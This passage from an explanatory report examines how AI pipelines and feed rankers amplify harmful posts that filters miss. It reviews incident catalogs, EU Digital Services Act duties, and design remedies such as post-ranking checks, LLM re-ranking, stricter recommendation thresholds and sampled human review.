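Records of past failures could help analysts decide which interactions to examine first. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incidents from systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymized company reports. The paper sorts the incidents into 23 failure modes in five groups: retrieving documents (38 incidents), generating text (31), using tools (29), coordinating the steps (28), and passing data between components (24).

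In one incident, a company's scheduled update changed the model that converts documents into numbers for searching, but not the one that converts users' questions. The search kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. About half of the incidents were silent failures like this one. On average, staff took 4.2 days to notice a silent failure but 12 minutes to notice a crash.

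The percentages describe this collection rather than AI systems in general. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a written analysis of the cause and that had affected users or alerted an engineer on call. This excludes failures that nobody noticed, so silent failures are probably more common than the percentages indicate. The open-source reports come mostly from users of two toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the company reports come from a few organizations.

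The collection also cannot support Paul and Nandy's broader claim that such systems fail between components rather than within them. They classified every incident by the boundary where it began, so they had no category for failures within a component. Two researchers sorted the incidents and agreed closely, but they measured their agreement after two rounds of resolving differences, which would have raised it.

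At least one of Paul and Nandy's examples cannot have happened as described. They report that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs, so a test for equality failed and the system dropped 23% of its results. The standard number format in both programming languages involved stores those two numerals as the same value, so the test would have succeeded. The incident may have had another cause, but the error casts doubt on how carefully Paul and Nandy checked the reports.

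Paul and Nandy then built a system with six components and deliberately caused each of the 23 failures, with and without various protections. Cutting off a failing component reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. With three or more protections, the average recovery time fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.4.

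These results show that the protections can work, but the sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over to other systems:

- The injected failures came from the same list that the protections were meant to address, so the tests do not show how the protections handle unforeseen problems.
- The comparison system had only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that many real teams also retry failed requests automatically, which would have made the comparison harder to win.
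- The paper does not report how often the quality checks stopped good outputs.
- Recovery in minutes says little about silent failures that take days to notice.

The paper and Paul and Nandy's conference slides also describe the experiment differently. The paper says that no single protection addresses more than 40% of the failure modes. In the slides, 40% is the largest reduction in recovery time from a single protection, and the comparison uses "matched incident cohorts", which the paper does not mention.

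The catalog is most useful as a checklist for systems that retrieve documents or use tools. It is less useful for a feed, because none of the paper's 15 failure modes involves a ranker or a training process that favors bad items.

### When no company sees the whole system

Both hazard analysis and incident reports require someone who knows how the components fit together. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that often nobody does. One company may train a language model, another host it, and a third add safety filters and company documents, while users add their own settings. Each party sees and controls only its own part.

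Neumann and Singh distinguish two common kinds of audit. One examines a single component, such as a model, in isolation. The other tests the finished application from outside, which can reveal a harmful result but not how the components produced it. They call for audits that follow the cascade, their term for the interactions between components.

One of their examples is a platform that buys content moderation from another company. The platform penalizes posts that the service flags and distributes the rest widely. In the running example, the supplier could truthfully advertise that its filter catches 90% of harmful posts, but it would not know that the platform's ranker makes the missed posts 17 times as common among the posts shown. The platform could measure this, but it might not know what kinds of posts the supplier trained the filter on or when the supplier last changed it.

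Publishing a model's weights would not be enough to allow analysis of the whole system, because the filters, instructions and databases around the model could remain secret. Systems with agents are even harder to analyze, since an agent may choose its tools during a task, and the chain of components can differ each time.

Neumann and Singh propose recording how data change as they pass between components, and testing safety components in different configurations. They suggest revealing some details only to selected parties, because full disclosure could help attackers, who might use a published safety instruction to find ways around it. The paper is a conceptual argument with invented examples, and it does not measure how often such interactions cause harm or how much the proposed audits would cost.

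### What EU law requires platforms to assess

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms responsible for examining the whole system. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks from their services at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to critically affect those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

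The assessment must consider how these factors influence the risks: the design of the recommender system, content moderation, advertising systems, the platform's rules and their enforcement, and its use of data. The Act also explicitly covers amplification, requiring platforms to analyze how the "rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content affects the risks.

Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their recommender systems. Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit every year.

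The Act does not require a method such as STPA or set a limit on amplification. A platform could therefore describe its filter in one chapter of its assessment and its ranker in another, without measuring how much the ranker amplifies the filter's misses. The auditors and the European Commission judge whether that is good enough. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

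## Design changes that limit amplification, and their costs

A platform can try to change any of the three ratios in the odds formula. It can attract fewer harmful posts, improve its filter, or make its ranker favor harmful posts less. What users post changes slowly, so most design changes target the filter and the ranker.

### A second check after ranking

An extra check takes the least work after the ranker has run, when few items remain. In the running example with the cut-off at 3, the ranker shows about 135 of the 98,110 items that passed the filter. Suppose a second filter stops 80% of harmful items and 1% of benign ones.

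| Second filter | Items it checks | Benign items it stops | Harmful share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Before ranking, independent of the first | 98,110 | 980 | 0.3% |
| After ranking, independent of the first | 135 | 1 | 0.3% |
| After ranking, catches 30% of the first filter's misses | 135 | 1 | 1.2% |

Running the independent filter after the ranker instead of before it leaves the feed equally clean and cuts the number of checks from 98,110 to 135. This makes slow, accurate checks practical. If a person needs a minute per item, the checks take a little over two hours instead of more than 1,600.

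The filter in the last row also stops 80% of harmful items overall, but its misses overlap with the first filter's (correlation about 0.42). A platform should therefore choose a second filter by how well it catches high-ranking items that the first one misses.

Personalized feeds reduce the savings because each user has a different set of top posts. The platform can reuse each verdict, but it still has to check every post that appears in any feed. The check also delays the feed. A person cannot review a post while a user waits for the page to load, so the platform has to show something else in the meantime.

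A question-answering system can use the same approach by running an expensive checker only on the answer it is about to submit.

### Re-ranking with a language model

A second check can also move suspect items down instead of removing them. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested this on lists of 20 YouTube videos. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, compared the descriptions of two videos at a time and picked the more harmful one, or neither. A video got a point each time it was picked, and the videos with the fewest points went to the top.

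They compared this with sorting by the scores of two commercial classifiers, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. The table shows results for lists in which six of the 20 videos were harmful.

| Order of the list | Average position of the first harmful video |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 |
| Perspective | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5, without a definition of harm | 5.0 |
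| GPT-3.5, with a definition or examples | 5.4 |
| Perfect | 15 |

The language model did best, but it was still far from a perfect order.

The paper also reports that the harmless share of the first five videos rose from 73% to 87%, but these figures better fit the share of harmful videos that stayed out of the first five. They cannot be the harmless share, because that would be about 90% in randomly ordered lists with 10% harmful videos, and the paper gives 70.5%. The share of harmful videos that stayed out would be about 75% in any random order. If the paper measured that, harmful videos made up about 33% of the first five before re-ranking, 23% with OpenAI's tool and 15% with GPT-3.5.

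The advantage depended on the data and the model. The YouTube labels included clickbait and misinformation, which a toxicity classifier is not designed to detect. On a set of toxic comments, the first harmful item appeared at position 13.4 with Perspective, 10.0 with OpenAI's tool and 8.7 with the best version of GPT-3.5. Perspective may have had an unfair advantage there, because its developer released the comments and probably trained it on them. On hate speech, all three methods were nearly perfect. With Llama2-13B, a smaller open model, the re-ranked YouTube lists were worse than those from OpenAI's tool.

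Comparing every pair in a list of 20 takes 380 queries, because there are 190 pairs and the method asks about each in both orders. A classifier needs only 20 queries. Oak and colleagues also warn that a model's biases could cause it to rank minority or controversial views lower. Their lists were random samples with no engagement ranking and no users, so the experiment didn't measure amplification or lost engagement.

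### Stricter checks for wider distribution

A platform can tolerate more uncertainty about a post that reaches 50 people than about one that reaches a million. Some platforms therefore apply stricter rules to posts they recommend than to posts from accounts a user already follows. Arcamona and colleagues describe this distinction on Instagram. Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility* likewise allows some content to stay on Snapchat but limits it to friends, subscribers or other narrow audiences. As early as 2017, a spokesperson told Poynter that Snapchat was not designed to let just anyone broadcast to a big audience without approval.

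In the running example, the platform could keep its present threshold for removing posts and use a stricter one for the top of the feed. With the harm-score distributions assumed earlier, a threshold that misses 5% of harmful items instead of 10% would exclude another 50 harmful items and 1,467 benign ones. The harmful share of the feed would fall from 1.7% to about 0.9%. Only about two of the benign items would have scored above 3, and all 1,467 would remain available to followers. Using the stricter threshold for removal would reduce the harmful share of the feed by the same amount but delete all 1,467 benign items.

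In 2025 Ofcom proposed a rule of this kind, under which platforms would not recommend a post that showed signs of being illegal until they had reviewed it. Reviewing all 1,517 excluded items at two minutes each would take about 51 hours a day. About three of them score above 3, and reviewing only those would take a few minutes. But a legitimate post about breaking news could lose most of its audience even if the review took only a few hours.

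Ofcom's final decisions put more emphasis on children. Its *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, recommends that certain services act to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. The minister responsible for online safety laid the changes before Parliament the same day (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

A platform can also check posts once they reach a certain number of views. Suppose that of the 100 harmful posts the filter missed, 90 would get 100 views each, nine would get 10,000 each and one would get a million, for a total of about 1.1 million. A check at 1,000 views would cover only one post in ten. If it stopped 80% of the harmful posts it covered, the expected total would fall 79%, to 235,000.

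Most of that benefit depends on catching the one post with a million views. The check would miss it one time in five, and the day's total would then barely fall. The check also doesn't protect the first 1,000 viewers, and an author could evade it by posting many copies, unless the platform added the copies' views together.

False rejections also do more harm at this stage because they affect popular posts. If benign posts had the same distribution of views and the check wrongly stopped 1% of those it examined, about 98 benign posts a day would lose an average of 108,000 views each.

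Some evidence supports giving widely shared posts the extra scrutiny. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found that the link between sharing and low quality was especially strong for posts with long chains of resharing. But neither Instagram nor Snap says in its account how much its stricter rules reduce exposure.

### Signals available only at viewing time

A classifier that runs at upload can examine only the post and what the platform knows about its author. Later, viewers' reactions may reveal what the classifier missed. Instagram Engineering's *Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram* calls this a "write-path" classifier and distinguishes it from a "read-path" classifier, which runs when a user requests a page. Instagram added a read-path classifier to Explore, its page of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Each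 time someone opened the page, the classifier scored every candidate post using its content and recent signals such as comments.

New signals can change an estimate greatly. In the running example, the median harmful post that the filter misses has an estimated 1.8% chance of violating the rules. Suppose viewers then leave comments calling it a scam, and such comments are 30 times as common on harmful posts as on benign ones. The odds rise from 0.018 to 0.55, a probability of about 35%. The read-path classifier lowers the filter's miss rate in the odds formula for posts that have already attracted attention.

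Instagram's engineers call the model extremely successful but give no figures. They still needed filters at upload because some violations are so rare that the read-path model had too few examples to learn from. Also, if most candidates were bad, filtering them at the last moment would leave the ranker too little to choose from.

The main drawback is that someone has to see a harmful post before anyone can react to it. People can also fake the signals. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter users reported posts strategically to benefit themselves or a cause, and note that some platforms cap the influence of such reports. Without a cap, a coordinated group could bury lawful posts it disliked.

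Scores that depend on live signals can also shift suddenly when one breaks. Instagram Engineering therefore advises against fixed thresholds. One alternative is to recalibrate the model daily against labelled data. Instagram chose instead to filter by percentile, so the filter always stops the same share of posts.

Percentiles introduce their own error if the share of harmful posts changes. The filter in the running example stops 1.89% of posts. If the number of harmful posts doubled to 2,000 and the total stayed at 100,000, a fixed threshold would still miss 10% of them, or 200. A filter that always stopped the top 1.89% would miss about 400.

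### When a high score outweighs a penalty

A ranking penalty works only if it is large compared with the differences in engagement. In Allen's formula for Instagram search, a harmful post outranks a benign one when

difference in P(engagement) > 10 × difference in P(violating)

A probability of engagement cannot exceed 1, so engagement cannot make up for a difference of more than 0.1 in the estimated chance of a violation. But if engagement scores have no upper limit, a popular enough post can overcome any fixed penalty.

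Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarized a Washington Post article on leaked documents. This pushed most such posts far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top. One employee worried in writing that "civic demotions" were "not working."

How often this happens depends on the tail of the score distribution. If the number of harmful posts above a cut-off halves whenever the cut-off doubles, as under one power law, then halving their scores removes only half of them from the top of the feed, however strict the cut-off. With the normal distributions of the running example, subtracting one point from every harmful item would remove 94% of those above a cut-off of 3.

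If a hard limit bars posts with an estimated violation risk above 10% from recommendations, no amount of engagement can override it. The drawback is that a post rated 9.9% gets full distribution while one rated 10.1% gets none. Neither a penalty nor a limit helps when the classifier rates a harmful post at 0.5%.

For some of those posts, a platform could penalize uncertainty as well as estimated risk. Suppose the classifier rates two posts at 2%, but the plausible range is 1–3% for the first and 0–20% for the second, which is in a language the classifier has rarely seen. If the platform used the top of each range, Allen's formula would subtract 0.3 points from the first and 2 from the second. But this would also hold back lawful posts in less common languages and on new topics, and it would hinder exploration, since engineers learn about uncertain items by showing them.

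### Changing what the score rewards

Facebook also changed the engagement part of its score, which had counted an emoji reaction such as "angry" or "love" as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxicity. Nieman Lab reports that when Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. The change seems to have lowered the selection ratio without reducing engagement.

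In another test, Facebook predicted whether a user would dismiss a post, for example by clicking the X in its corner, and used the prediction in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that this reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10% and raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3%. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so the model had relatively little data to learn from.

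New signals can also introduce new errors. In 2018 Facebook overhauled its score to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, but the score could not distinguish a friendly conversation from a quarrel. That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that publishers' most divisive posts were going viral, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal. One BuzzFeed post about white people received 16,000 comments, many of them criticizing it or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly.

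Facebook's own satisfaction survey would not have revealed this. In a 2018 test, the overhaul raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%.

Surveys about individual posts are more specific, but small changes in wording can alter the answers. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger other people.

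Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent field test of new ranking scores in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X and installed a browser extension that altered the top 30 to 50 items of each feed. For up to six months around the 2024 election, each user saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources.

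Averaged over the five alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of feelings. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, but their well-being and knowledge of the news did not change.

Stray and colleagues conclude that such changes need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. The effects on time spent were small, but they combine five different rankers, so they do not show how demoting toxic posts alone affects time spent. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts altogether, users spent less time on the platforms. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and people writing posts had no reason to adapt to a ranking that so few people used.

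### Selecting less aggressively

A platform can also reduce the selection ratio without knowing which posts are harmful, by relying less on extreme scores. In the running example, about 2,250 items score above 2. If the platform filled its 135 slots with a random selection of these instead of taking every item above 3, the harmful share would fall from 1.7% to 0.7%. But the feed would be less engaging, since the average score of the benign items would fall from 3.3 to 2.4.

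The experiments closest to this change replaced ranked feeds with mostly chronological ones, a much more drastic step. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months in 2020, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In an earlier Facebook test, time spent was down only 3% after ten days but still falling when the test ended, so short tests can understate the loss.

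Chronological feeds also drop the ranker's quality terms, and Arcamona and colleagues add that these feeds reward people for posting constantly. A random draw from the high-scoring items would avoid both problems if the platform applied its penalties before the draw.

A chronological feed still reflects the accounts a user chose to follow, so it does not isolate the effect of the ranker. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a cleaner experiment, in which a large platform gave 2 million randomly selected users posts picked at random. It also notes that any change to a feed may have little effect on the behavior of users with fixed preferences for hostile content.

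### Reviewing a random sample

Every change described above requires an estimate of how many harmful items the filter misses and how high they rank. LinkedIn uses user reports to decide which posts its human reviewers see first. But reports miss many violations, so the estimate has to come from a random sample of the items that passed the filter.

Sampling different parts of the ranking at different rates makes this practical. In the running example, reviewers could label all 135 items in the feed and one in a hundred of the rest, or about 1,115 items a day. On average they would find 2.3 misses in the feed and 0.98 elsewhere. Each miss found outside the feed counts as 100, so the estimated total is 2.3 + 98, or about 100. Without that weighting, it would look as if 70% of the filter's misses reached the feed, instead of 2.3%.

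One day's estimate would be very rough because it depends on whether reviewers happen to find zero, one or two misses in the large group. After 30 days they would have labelled about 33,000 items and found roughly 98 misses. Engineers could then retrain the filter on these, which would lower its miss rate and reduce the gap that selective labelling leaves in its training data.

Reviewers can also label posts before anyone sees them. Showing users random posts would produce engagement data, but 10,000 such views would expose people to about ten harmful posts. Platforms can instead survey a random sample of views of the posts they already show. Cunningham and colleagues note that this avoids a bias in engagement data, most of which comes from a small fraction of users.

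Random samples are too small to evaluate every experiment. When Instagram's engineers tried to label posts from each test by hand, the margins of error were so wide that they often could not tell whether a change had helped. They then used human labels to estimate how often posts with a given classifier score were violations, and applied those rates to all the posts in an experiment instead.

This gives more precise results but can miss an increase in harmful posts. Suppose 0.5% of posts with a certain low score are harmful, and a new ranker promotes only the harmful ones. The method would still estimate that 0.5% of the promoted posts are harmful, because their scores have not changed. To detect the increase, reviewers would have to label a fresh sample of what the new ranker shows.
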